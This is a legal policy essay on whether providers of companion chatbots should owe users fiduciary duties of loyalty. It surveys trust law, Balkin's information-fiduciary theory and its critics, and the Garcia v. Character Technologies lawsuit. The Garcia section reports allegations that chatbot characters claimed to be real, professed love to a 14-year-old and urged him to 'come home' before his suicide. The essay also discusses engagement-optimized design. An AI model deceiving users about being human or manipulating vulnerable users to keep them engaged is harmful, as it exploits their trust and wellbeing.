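# Should providers of emotionally intimate AI owe their users fiduciary duties?

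## What a fiduciary duty is and why companion AI raises the question

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in the interest of another person, called the beneficiary. It binds people who hold discretionary power over someone else's affairs, such as trustees, lawyers and company directors. Companion AI means conversational systems designed, marketed or simply used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users tell these systems things they might otherwise tell a close friend or a therapist, while the provider, the company that offers the system, decides how it answers, what it remembers and what it costs.

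Some legal scholars and American legislators want providers to owe their users fiduciary duties, above all a duty of loyalty. They build on law professor Jack Balkin's older proposal to treat businesses entrusted with personal data as "information fiduciaries". Critics doubt that law made for trustees can fit a product that many adults use for fun.

### A trustee and her bakery

Suppose a grandmother leaves $300,000 in trust for her grandson and names a family friend as trustee. The friend owns a bakery, believes in the business, and puts $60,000 of the trust's money into it. She has breached her duty as trustee, even though the bakery thrives and the trust's stake is worth $90,000 two years later.

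The Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty*, a section of that state's trust code, requires a trustee to run the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". If she deals with trust property for her own account, the grandson may void the deal. Even if she had owned only a share of the bakery, the law would presume a conflict as long as that share might affect her judgment. She could have made the investment properly if the grandmother had authorized it in the terms of the trust, a court had approved it, or the grandson had consented. She may also take reasonable pay for her work as trustee.

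It doesn't matter whether the bakery was a good investment. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) explains that this rule, which lawyers call "no further inquiry", applies even when the trust lost nothing or came out ahead. Only the beneficiary can void the deal, so the grandson can keep an investment that did well. If he objects, the remedies include undoing the transaction, damages, and disgorgement, which makes the trustee give up her gains.

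Langbein thinks the rule is too harsh. It took shape two centuries ago, when courts of equity were bad at establishing facts and trustees could easily hide what they had done. Both problems are smaller now. He would let the trustee defend herself by proving that she made the investment prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest, even if she also gained. The disagreement matters for companion AI because every commercial provider profits from its users. Under the strict rule, almost any design choice that raised revenue would be suspect unless the user had consented to it. Under Langbein's version, a provider could keep the profit if it proved that the choice also served the user.

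### The four duties

Loyalty is the duty not to put one's own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the beneficiary's. It requires a fiduciary to avoid conflicts of interest, a rule the bakery owner broke when she invested. It also forbids a fiduciary to profit from the position without the beneficiary's fully informed consent.

The UK Supreme Court considered the second rule in *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025). Several men in senior positions had diverted a business opportunity from the companies they served and exploited it for themselves. They argued that they should keep whatever they could have earned without any breach. All seven judges ruled against them, though not for the same reasons. Lord Briggs, writing for four of the seven, held that such profits belong to the beneficiary from the moment the fiduciary makes them.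 The rule is meant to remove temptation, and a defense of "I would have made it anyway" would restore it. A court can still let the fiduciary keep an allowance for work and skill.

The duty of care requires a fiduciary to act with reasonable competence and attention. A trustee who gambles the whole fund on one volatile stock, in which she has no stake, is careless but not disloyal. Confidentiality forbids a fiduciary from disclosing or exploiting what the beneficiary confided. Candor requires a fiduciary to tell the beneficiary facts that matter to their interests in the relationship. The bakery owner, for example, should at least have told the grandson who owned the bakery.

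American lawyers usually treat loyalty and care as the primary fiduciary duties and work out the rest profession by profession. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) tabulate the duties of each profession, classing confidentiality under loyalty for doctors and under care for lawyers. Some duties are more specific. Trustees must follow a detailed rule on prudent investing, and doctors must obtain informed consent. Nobody has yet settled the equivalent details for chatbot providers, so a bill that merely declared them fiduciaries would leave the courts to decide most of what their duties require.

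### Fiduciaries by status and fiduciaries on the facts

Some people, such as trustees and lawyers, are fiduciaries because of their position. They owe loyalty from the first day, and the beneficiary does not have to prove that any special trust existed. Others become fiduciaries through their conduct. According to Benthall and Shekman, courts may find a fiduciary relationship where someone cultivates another person's trust, claims expertise, gives advice that the person relies on, and has the person's complete trust.

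The second route is difficult in commercial dealings. In the car-finance appeals that led to the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Respondents) v Close Brothers Limited (Appellant)* (2025), dealers had arranged credit for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders, which they disclosed only partly or not at all. The customers argued that the dealers had been acting as their fiduciaries. The court disagreed, holding that a fiduciary takes on responsibility for another person's property or affairs when he knows, or ought to know, that the other expects loyalty in return. A car dealer does not do this, the court reasoned, because he is plainly trying to sell a car, and an offer to find the best finance deal is not an offer to act altruistically. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the court drew a comparison with a waiter who recommends a wine.

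English judgments do not bind American courts, where families have brought most of the companion chatbot cases so far, but the English reasoning still shows why a fiduciary claim is difficult. A seller is a fiduciary only if it has undertaken to be loyal, so a customer's trust is not enough. Litigation against the companion company Character.AI has raised the question of whether a chatbot's assurances can amount to such an undertaking.

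### What loyalty adds to other law

One of the car buyers, Marcus Johnson, still won his case. The UK Supreme Court found his relationship with the lender unfair under consumer credit law and awarded him the commission with interest, about what he would have recovered from a disloyal fiduciary. But non-disclosure alone would not necessarily have been enough. The judges also considered the size of the commission (25% of the sum advanced and 55% of the total charge for credit) and paperwork that gave a false impression of a choice among lenders. They counted his failure to read any of the paperwork against him. If the dealer had been a fiduciary, taking the commission without informed consent would have been a breach in itself.

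Contract law gives even less protection of this kind. It holds each side to its promises and otherwise leaves both free to pursue their own interests. That works when the parties can write down what they care about. Benthall and Shekman argue that users of digital services cannot do this, because hardly anyone reads the terms and nobody could specify in advance everything a complex system might do with their data. Fiduciary duty adds a general standard that a court applies afterwards to choices the contract never mentioned.

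Negligence law imposes a duty of care, but it only compensates for losses. The grandson whose trust grew by $30,000 has no loss to show. A chatbot user who spent two years and several hundred dollars on a companion that steered every conversation toward renewing the subscription might also struggle to show a loss that courts recognize. A duty of loyalty would cover the steering itself, even if the user could not prove a loss.

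A fiduciary can still be paid. Langbein describes a dentist who says he needs a thousand-dollar gold crown and will profit from supplying it. A mechanic who recommends a new cooling system has the same incentive. Doctors are allowed to have this conflict, and the main safeguard is their professional obligation to act in the patient's interest. For a company that charges by the month, the paid professional is probably a closer model than the trustee.

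### Companion AI, its users and its revenue

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a companion by its persistent character and continuing relationship with the user, whereas a general assistant answers a question and the session ends. Dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI easily fit this definition. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) puts Replika at more than 40 million users and Character.AI at more than 25 million, though such totals can include people who tried an app once.

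General assistants are harder to classify. People also confide in ChatGPT, and xAI's assistant Grok has a companion mode with animated characters for paying subscribers. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state legislature, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that policymakers gain nothing by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the underlying models and the risky design features are the same.

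Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship vary. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% for finding information and 25% for fun or entertainment. Among adults under 30, the share who use chatbots for emotional support is twice the overall figure, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

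Other estimates are higher. JCOTS cites a British government survey in which around a third of respondents had used AI chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Browning repeats a widely quoted finding, based on online posts, that therapy and companionship became the top use of generative AI in 2025. Pew's representative sample is the better guide for American adults. Even 10 percent of US adults is more than 25 million people, and ChatGPT's mobile app alone has reached a billion monthly users worldwide, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

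Teenagers use companions far more. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense in which nearly three-quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion and over half used one at least a few times a month.

Dedicated companion apps are still a small business. Claypool cites data from the analytics firm Appfigures showing 337 active, revenue-generating apps worldwide, with projected revenue of a little over $120 million for 2025. By comparison, Sensor Tower expected in-app purchases across all AI apps to pass $4 billion in the first half of 2026.

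Most consumer AI companies charge their users directly. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a report for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds that essentially all revenue has come from subscriptions and usage charges, and that only 4.5% of US consumers were paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. Companion apps may be an exception. *Character AI*, from the tracking site AppGoblin, estimates that the company's iPhone app earns 64% of its revenue from advertising and 36% from in-app purchases. These are outside estimates for one app on one platform, but they suggest that the company earns more the longer people use the app.

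Conversations are also worth money to providers, who use them to improve their models. Browning warns that some can share the data with third parties for targeted advertising. A provider may therefore earn more when a user renews, stays longer, buys an extra or discloses something private. These behaviors can reflect satisfaction, but they can also result from engagement optimization, which means designing or training a system to increase them whether or not the user is better off.

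### The case on each side

Unlike a car dealer, Replika presents what it sells as a friend. Its website, as Claypool quotes it, offers a companion "who cares" and is "Always on your side." This comes close to an explicit promise of loyalty, made to people who may badly need it to be true. Claypool also cites a business-school case study reporting that Replika's own research found its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness or divorce. These users share the kind of confidences they might share with a therapist, but they cannot see what the provider has trained the system to achieve, or bargain over it. On this view, a company that wins trust by posing as a friend, and holds this much power over the friendship, has no good reason to be exempt from the duties that come with trust elsewhere.

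The case against fiduciary duties starts from the fact that companion AIs are consumer products and most adults know it. Character.AI's iPhone app is listed in the Entertainment category. Far more Americans use chatbots for fun than for companionship, and someone who pays for a romance role-play can know full well that a company is selling it. The UK Supreme Court would not readily infer that a party with an obvious financial interest had promised selfless loyalty.

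A fiduciary duty also raises the question of who decides what a user's best interests are. An adult who likes spending evenings with a fictional lover may not want the provider to judge whether this is good for him, and a provider legally required to judge might well offer a worse companion. In a study of 1,006 student users of Replika that Browning cites, more than 63% said it had eased their loneliness or anxiety. These users had chosen the app and were reporting on themselves, but a poorly designed duty could take that benefit away. Other laws already cover some of the worst conduct. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker five million euros in 2025 without relying on a fiduciary duty.

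Both kinds of user open the same app, and the provider often cannot tell them apart. A person can also move from one group to the other without noticing, for example when a role-play that began as a joke becomes where they talk about their marriage. A court that decides on the facts of each case can take account of that change, but only for one user at a time and usually after the harm. A legislature has to decide in advance when the duty applies, for everyone who downloads the app.

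## Balkin's information fiduciary proposal and Khan and Pozen's objections

A legislature that wants to impose fiduciary duties on a software company needs a reason to treat it like a doctor rather than a car dealer. Legal scholars have been looking for one since at least 2001. In a post on his TeachPrivacy blog, the law professor Daniel Solove credits the earliest version to Ian Kerr, who argued that year that some relationships between online service providers and users had "all of the constituent elements of a fiduciary relationship". Solove came to a similar view independently in his 2004 book *The Digital Person*. He thought companies that collect personal information should have to meet the standard Judge Cardozo described for trustees in 1928, one "stricter than the morals of the market place". He wanted to build new privacy rules from the ideas behind fiduciary law, and did not claim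 that courts could simply apply the existing rules.

Jack Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale, made the idea of information fiduciaries famous. In a 2014 blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, he began with a problem he used in class, which was how the government can protect privacy online without violating the First Amendment's protection of speech. He gave a full answer in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). The same year, he and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard turned it into a legislative proposal in *The Atlantic*. He applied the theory to Facebook in a 2018 lecture and replied to his critics in 2020.

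The most prominent of those critics are David Pozen of Columbia Law School and Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Pozen (2019) announced their critique on Balkin's blog in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, where he called the theory "enormously influential". Mark Zuckerberg had sounded supportive, and more than a dozen Democratic senators had sponsored the Data Care Act, which would have written the theory into federal law.

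### From doctors to platforms

Balkin starts with lawyers, doctors and accountants. They learn things that could harm their clients, and the law already restricts what they may do with that knowledge. He calls these professionals information fiduciaries because they have taken on "special duties with respect to the information they obtain" through the relationship, according to the definition quoted in *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020).

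He then asks which features of these relationships justify the duties, and whether online companies share them. *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age* (Balkin 2018) uses Facebook as an example. People depend on the company for a service that many find indispensable. The company learns a great deal about them, while they know almost nothing about how it operates. This makes them vulnerable, because the company could use what it knows to manipulate them for profit. To use the service, they have to trust the company not to do so. In Balkin's view, these are the standard reasons the law recognizes fiduciary relationships.

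In his summary of the 2016 article, Balkin adds that online companies encourage their users to trust them, as professionals do with clients, but keep their operations secret. This focus on the company's conduct brings the theory closer to the UK Supreme Court's reasoning in the car-finance appeals, where a customer's trust alone was not enough. Balkin argues that a business that asks for trust should not be able to behave like a stranger bargaining at arm's length, or escape through the fine print. The duties exist on top of the contract, since a company could otherwise abolish them by rewriting its privacy policy.

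An information fiduciary's duties are narrower than a doctor's. In 2014 Balkin wrote that they should fit the service a company provides and the dependence it encourages. Because online businesses rely on trade secrets, their duties of candor and the limits on self-dealing might be looser. A small company can be an information fiduciary, and neither being large nor having a search function is enough to make a company one.

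Haupt suggests that platforms resemble trustees more than they resemble professionals. The difference matters because a professional may earn a fee from the advice she gives, while a trustee may not keep any profit from the trust without consent.

Most steps of Balkin's argument fit companion AI better than they fit Facebook, since users confide more in a companion and providers openly ask for their trust when marketing it. But his theory is about information, and a provider that makes its companion more flattering to everyone may make users more dependent without using any particular user's secrets against them.

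In his 2018 lecture, Balkin describes the incentive to "manipulate and even addict" users as a potential conflict of interest, and he lists non-manipulation among a fiduciary's duties. But his proposed remedy mainly limits what companies do with data. A statute for AI companions would also have to cover product design.

### Con artists and loyal companies

Balkin's information fiduciary owes its users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Care and confidentiality require a company to keep data secure and to share it only with recipients who accept the same duties, so that the obligations "run with the data". Under the duty of loyalty, the company must not use the data to benefit itself at its users' expense and must work to avoid conflicts of interest with them.

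Balkin's main illustration is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist, paid about 300,000 people a dollar each to sign in through Facebook and take a personality quiz. Facebook's rules at the time also let him collect data on their friends, which brought the total to some 87 million people. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Balkin argues that Facebook breached its duties of care and confidentiality by failing to vet Kogan or check what he did with the data. Facebook was also slow to get the data back after it learned what had happened. Balkin argues that Facebook was disloyal more broadly because it gave outside companies access to users' data and took a share of the revenue while those companies manipulated its users.

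The proposal in *The Atlantic* asked for less. As Pozen described it in an interview with Fitch (2020), *They Are Not Your Fiduciaries*, a new federal statute would let companies choose to become information fiduciaries. They would promise not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly against their users or to abuse their trust, which Balkin summarized as not acting like "con artists". In exchange, the statute would displace a wide range of state and local privacy laws.

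Balkin's proposal would bar a provider from acting like a con artist, who wins someone's confidence in order to use it against them. Suppose a man tells his companion app that his wife has left, that he drinks at night and that he is afraid of losing the house. The provider could still charge him every month. It could probably show him advertisements too, since Balkin opposes a ban on targeted advertising. But it could not pass the conversation to a predatory lender, or wait until he says he can't bear to be alone and then offer him a more expensive plan.

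Suppose a provider doesn't lie to a user or misuse his secrets, but trains its companion to be so agreeable that he talks to it for four hours a night and stops calling his brother. A standard that only forbids providers from acting like con artists would barely cover this case, though a duty to put the user's interests first plainly would. Much of the disagreement between Balkin and his critics is about which of these two standards he is proposing.

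### Why Balkin thought the First Amendment would allow it

American companies can challenge privacy laws as restrictions on speech, and sometimes win. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and disclosure of doctors' prescription records. Balkin expected technology companies to argue similarly that their customers' data is speech or knowledge, and that the government may not limit its use or sale.

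His answer relies on the relationship between the parties. A stranger who learns something embarrassing about you may have a First Amendment right to repeat it, but your lawyer or doctor generally does not. If a company stands in a similar relationship to its users, the government can restrict what the company does with their confidences without violating the First Amendment. This holds even though social networks are new, because the law has also placed duties of confidence on professions that arose after the amendment was ratified in 1791.

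Pozen told Fitch that this was a "First Amendment fantasy". He said that in *National Institute of Family & Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech differently from other speech. He added that even the cases most helpful to Balkin stress the fiduciary's close, personal relationship with the client, and that Facebook has no such relationship with billions of users.

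Companion apps weaken his second point, because their conversations are private, continuous and tailored to one person, even if nobody at the company knows who that person is. The first point is strongest against rules on what the companion may say. A ban on selling transcripts resembles the confidentiality rules Balkin has in mind, but a rule that a character may not beg a lonely user to stay restricts the words themselves. Courts have only begun to rule on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Balkin's rationale therefore supports a duty of confidentiality better than it supports a duty of loyalty that governs the conversation.

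### Duties to shareholders

Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, argue that these duties would conflict with those Balkin proposes. Facebook could serve its users better by making the site less addictive, playing down sensational posts and protecting privacy, but each change would threaten its revenue, so its directors would have to betray one group to satisfy the other. Khan and Pozen expect shareholders' interests to prevail unless legislators change corporate law, and they doubt that a duty that always gives way to someone else's interests deserves to be called fiduciary.

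A Delaware court has since confirmed part of the premise. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder claimed that the company's directors should consider investors' interests across the whole economy, not only as holders of Meta stock. Vice Chancellor Laster rejected the claim, holding that directors serve their stockholders as investors in that particular company. If directors need not consider the harm they do to their own shareholders' other investments, they have even less reason to put users first on their own initiative.

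The most detailed reply is *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch 2021), by Andrew Tuch, who teaches corporate law at Washington University in St. Louis. Tuch points out that the duties bind different parties, since the company would owe duties to its users while its directors would still owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. This arrangement already exists in finance. Goldman Sachs owes fiduciary duties to customers for whom it manages more than a trillion dollars, and its directors have the usual duties to shareholders. When the failed retailer eToys sued Goldman over its stock market flotation, New York's highest court accepted that the bank could owe eToys a fiduciary duty. Neither the court nor Goldman, in its briefs, mentioned a conflict with the directors' duties, although the argument might have helped the bank.

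Directors must also keep the company within the law. A Delaware director who knowingly has the company break a legal duty is disloyal to the company, even if the breach is profitable. So if a statute required Facebook to be loyal to its users, the directors' own duties would require them to make sure it complied. Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials, similarly describes shareholder primacy as operating "within the boundaries of contracts and regulations".

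Tuch adds that directors have wide freedom even without such a statute. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith for the company's benefit, and they rarely question that presumption. The well-known exception is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), which Tuch reports is believed to be the only case outside corporate takeovers in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximize shareholder value. Henry Ford had more or less told the court that his company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. *A Strong First Step* (2026) notes that some corporate law scholars deny that directors have any duty to maximize profits.

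Khan and Pozen report that Balkin accepted in conversation that directors' duties would have to be curtailed in important respects for his proposal to work. On Tuch's account, he didn't need to concede this, and Tuch's argument about Delaware law is stronger. If a statute makes the fiduciary duty compulsory, the objection based on directors' duties fails for a subscription companion, an advertising-funded one and a general assistant alike, because corporate law treats a legal obligation the same way regardless of how the company earns its revenue.

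The objection has more force against a voluntary scheme like the one in *The Atlantic*. Directors would decide whether to join with shareholders in mind, and an app that relies on advertising would have the most to lose by joining. A vague duty raises a similar problem. Pozen told Fitch that directors would keep putting shareholders first unless a reform left them no legal choice, and directors who aren't sure what loyalty requires still have a choice. Founders of small companion companies also often own a lot of stock, and Tuch concedes that directors who own stock have a personal reason to favor revenue whatever the law requires.

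Some companies that make general assistants, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose boards may have to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. This gives directors more room to forgo profit for users' sake. But the company chooses the benefit, and a duty to weigh the public's good is looser than a duty of loyalty to each user.

### A business that profits from the conflict

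Facebook is free for users and funded by advertisers, who get more for their money when users stay longer and reveal more. In *Symposium* (2019), a summary of their article, Khan and Pozen argue that such a company has little economic incentive to put users first. They don't see how it could do so without dismantling its advertising business, a step Balkin has ruled out.

Khan and Pozen also point to differences between Facebook and the professions. A doctor needs sensitive facts to treat a patient and brings expert judgment to the case. Facebook gives people access to a network, which it could do without tracking them across the internet, but it chooses to require their data in exchange. Patients also understand roughly what they have agreed to, whereas surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that the company collects data to classify their interests and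 traits.

Balkin accepts that targeted advertising can create a conflict of interest, and says it regularly has. He would allow the advertising but restrict what companies may do with the data behind it. He also does not think charging users would solve the problem, because subscribers might see fewer advertisements but their data could be just as valuable to the company and its partners. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), which Tuch quotes, Balkin wrote that his model covers any business that collects information from users in return for services, whether or not those users pay.

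Tuch replies that the law often imposes fiduciary duties on people, such as asset managers, because they have strong reasons to act in their own interest. He argues that digital companies that cannot meet the standard today will have to change. He notes that Khan and Pozen never claim the companies could not make a profit under strict duties, and that both want these businesses to change anyway.

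A legislature could therefore impose the duty, but the company might look very different afterward. The objection is strongest against a companion funded by advertising. Its provider sells users' attention, and the facts most useful to advertisers are often the ones users least want repeated. Character.AI's iPhone app appears to earn most of its revenue from advertising. A loyal provider would at least have to keep the content of conversations out of ad targeting, and might also have to stop treating longer sessions as a goal.

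The provider of a subscription companion is closer to a dentist who recommends a gold crown and is paid to fit it. The user is the customer, so the provider may lose him if it makes him miserable. But it may also lose him if he makes friends and no longer needs the app, so the objection partly holds. Khan and Pozen's point about unnecessary data hardly applies to companions of either kind, because an app can't console someone about a divorce without being told about it. Using what he says to train a later model is harder to justify as part of the service.

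General assistants also resemble the professions more than Facebook did. Solove mentions new features from OpenAI and Anthropic that analyze a person's medical records and give individual advice, and he thinks companies offering AI for healthcare or therapy should be information fiduciaries. Most requests to an assistant create little conflict of interest for a provider funded by subscriptions, since someone with a question about a tax form wants to finish quickly. The conflict grows when the assistant becomes a confidant or the provider starts selling advertising around its answers.

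### How much loyalty requires

Khan and Pozen also found the theory ambiguous. If companies must put users' interests above everything else, their business practices have to change fundamentally; otherwise, it is "unclear what work the concept is supposed to be doing". The con-artist standard does not require companies to put users first, so it faces the second objection. Pozen observed that state and federal laws already prohibit unfair, deceptive and fraudulent commercial practices, and that legislators could focus on enforcing those laws.

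Piety (2019), in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, doubts that even a rule against manipulation could have a clear limit, because she thinks virtually all advertising is manipulative. Marketers try a technique, measure whether people buy, and keep it if they do, even when people hate it.

Balkin concedes that much remains to be worked out. He writes that the practical meaning of loyalty will depend on the business, just as different professions have different duties today. Tuch agrees with the critics that advocates of the theory need to be more specific about the content and scope of the duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog tried to supply some of that detail in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). In a passage that Solove quotes, they would forbid companies to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with a trusting person's best interests, "but only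 to the extent of their exposure". Under that test, an app that knows what you are afraid of owes you far more than a shop that knows your shoe size. Because the rule covers design as well as data, it could also apply to a companion that is agreeable for four hours a night, though someone would still have to decide what the user's best interests are.

The objection is strongest for subscription companions. Suppose an app remembers a user's birthday, asks how her job interview went and seems pleased to hear from her. These features keep her subscribed, and they are also what she is paying for. A court could not tell from the features alone whether the provider had been disloyal. It would need to know why the provider built them and how it measured success.

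With an advertising-funded app, at least part of the duty is easy to write down. Advertisers may not learn what users said, and ads may not depend on it. With a general assistant, it is also hard to decide when the duty applies. Balkin's reasoning about search engines implies that help with a spreadsheet should not make a provider a fiduciary. But a user can move from the spreadsheet to the state of her marriage in one message, and the provider would have to recognize the change. Legislators could avoid some of this uncertainty by listing forbidden practices, though a longer list would leave less for a general duty of loyalty to cover.

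### Whether anyone would enforce it

Piety argues that fiduciary duties have not restrained corporate misconduct very well so far. Volkswagen's directors owed fiduciary duties while its engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. So did the directors of Harvey Weinstein's company when they approved a contract that set escalating fines for his misconduct. Courts seldom second-guess business decisions, and a conflict of interest usually survives challenge if the director discloses it and enough colleagues approve. Even when a claim succeeds, insurance or the company often pays.

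Khan and Pozen had a different worry about enforcement, which was that the bargain proposed in *The Atlantic* would have displaced state laws. Pozen credits state attorneys general with much of the work of developing privacy norms and pursuing deceptive companies, and he called the bargain "a raw deal for the public".

Piety's evidence concerns directors' duties to their companies, where the business judgment rule shields directors from liability. Tuch relies on the same leniency to argue that directors could safely favor users. Balkin models information fiduciaries on doctors and lawyers, and a client can sue a lawyer for misusing a confidence without having to overcome that rule. If companies find it profitable to breach their duties to users, Tuch would raise the penalties or the chance of detection. He sees no reason to think fiduciary duties would be less effective against such companies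 than other rules.

Solove adds that courts can hold outsiders liable for inducing a breach. In *Hammonds v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1965), an insurer was liable for persuading a doctor to betray a patient's confidence. The same principle could apply to an advertiser or data broker that bought users' conversations from a companion app.

All of this assumes that the user has a claim. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and considered Balkin's framework valuable as a model for legislation. Legislators can use it that way and leave state law in place, which would answer Pozen's complaint about the bargain.

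Piety's doubts are harder to answer when nobody outside the company can see the breach. If a company sells what users confide to its advertising-funded companion, it leaves a trail of contracts and data transfers, and Solove's principle gives the user a second defendant. A disloyal subscription app may leave no such trail, because the evidence lies in training targets and internal experiments, while the user sees only a warm companion and a monthly charge. General assistants raise the same problem, although a regulator could more easily monitor a few large providers than several hundred small apps.

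### Market power

Khan and Pozen feared that the fiduciary idea would displace bigger reforms. They traced many of the harms to Facebook's business model combined with its market dominance, which a duty of loyalty would not address. Pozen told Fitch that Zuckerberg's interest in the proposal "alone should give pause" to anyone who might want to break up Facebook.

Khan and Pozen would rather treat large platforms as infrastructure, like the railways and utilities that Progressive Era reformers regulated. That could mean rules against discrimination, limits on the lines of business a platform may enter, or a public alternative. They also compare collecting personal data to pollution, which suggests taxing it and imposing liability for "spills". Pozen mentions outright bans on some ways of earning revenue, as well as rules that let users take their data to a competitor.

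Balkin separated these questions from the start, writing in 2014 that whether a company is an information fiduciary depends on the trust and dependence it creates, not on whether it is a monopoly or a common carrier. Tuch wants legislators to keep considering structural reforms alongside fiduciary duties, and he thinks strict duties could themselves force some of the changes that Khan and Pozen favor. Pozen accepts that the two could be combined in theory. His doubt is political, so legal argument alone won't settle the disagreement. One of the proposal's main attractions has been its promise of light regulation, which structural reform cannot offer.

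The objection largely fails for subscription companions. Hundreds of small apps compete in this market, and a small company can exploit a lonely user as easily as a large one can. More competition might even make matters worse if apps compete by being harder to leave. Data portability would help, however, because a user who could take two years of shared history to another provider would lose less by leaving.

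Khan and Pozen have a stronger case when a companion is funded by advertising. A ban on using intimate conversations to target advertising would remove much of the incentive to collect confidences, whereas a duty of loyalty would leave that incentive in place and rely on someone to police how companies act on it. Their concern about dominance applies best to general assistants, since a few companies reach enormous numbers of people. Calling those companies fiduciaries might lead users to confide more than the duty protects. But breaking them up would not solve the loyalty problem, because each smaller company would still have a reason to keep a lonely user talking.

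## The Character.AI lawsuit and whether courts could already find a fiduciary duty

The best-known lawsuit over a companion chatbot relied on ordinary product liability and negligence law, not on Balkin's theory. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent, Alphabet. The parties settled before trial, but the judge had already issued a detailed ruling on what a chatbot provider may owe its users.

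### What Garcia alleged

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway had to decide whether the case could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. It let him chat with "Characters" created by the company or its users. Moving dots appeared while a character "typed", replies included fillers such as "Uhm", and many characters insisted, when asked, that they were real people. Sewell talked to a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy), but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of them, Daenerys Targaryen, exchanged declarations of love with him and asked him to "stay loyal to me". Some of his conversations on the app were sexual.

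Garcia alleged that her son was addicted within a couple of months. He quit the junior varsity basketball team, spent more time alone in his room, and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the Daenerys character. He began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but blamed social media, not knowing about Character.AI. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged a few last messages with the character, which urged him to "come home". He then took his own life.

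### Which claims survived

Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway dismissed only the emotional distress claim. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and any outrageous conduct had affected Sewell directly, not his mother. Conway let Garcia drop Alphabet from the case and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

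The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway held that it was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the missing age checks and the humanlike mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

For the negligence claim, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with him. Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide, but someone who takes custody and control of a person can acquire one, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. Her lawyers argued that the company's control over an app that targeted minors was enough, but Conway noted that they cited no authority for this.

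The judge found a duty on a different ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app's risks and could control them, which was enough for the judge to find such a duty. But this is only a duty of care. A power company owes it to a man who digs near its buried cable, without having to put his interests ahead of its own.

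The special-relationship argument therefore did not help Garcia, but it was about custody, which is a poor test of a fiduciary relationship because lawyers are fiduciaries and don't have custody of their clients. Conway did not have to decide whether the company had invited Sewell's trust and owed him loyalty in return.

The unjust enrichment claim came closer to a fiduciary remedy, because it concerns what the defendant gained. Garcia alleged that the company had taken Sewell's subscription fees and large amounts of his personal data, and had used the data to hold his attention and collect more. The defendants answered that he had received the premium features in exchange, but Conway was not prepared to say that this was adequate compensation. Adequate compensation would have defeated the claim, whereas a disloyal trustee must give up her profit even if the beneficiary received fair value.

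In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

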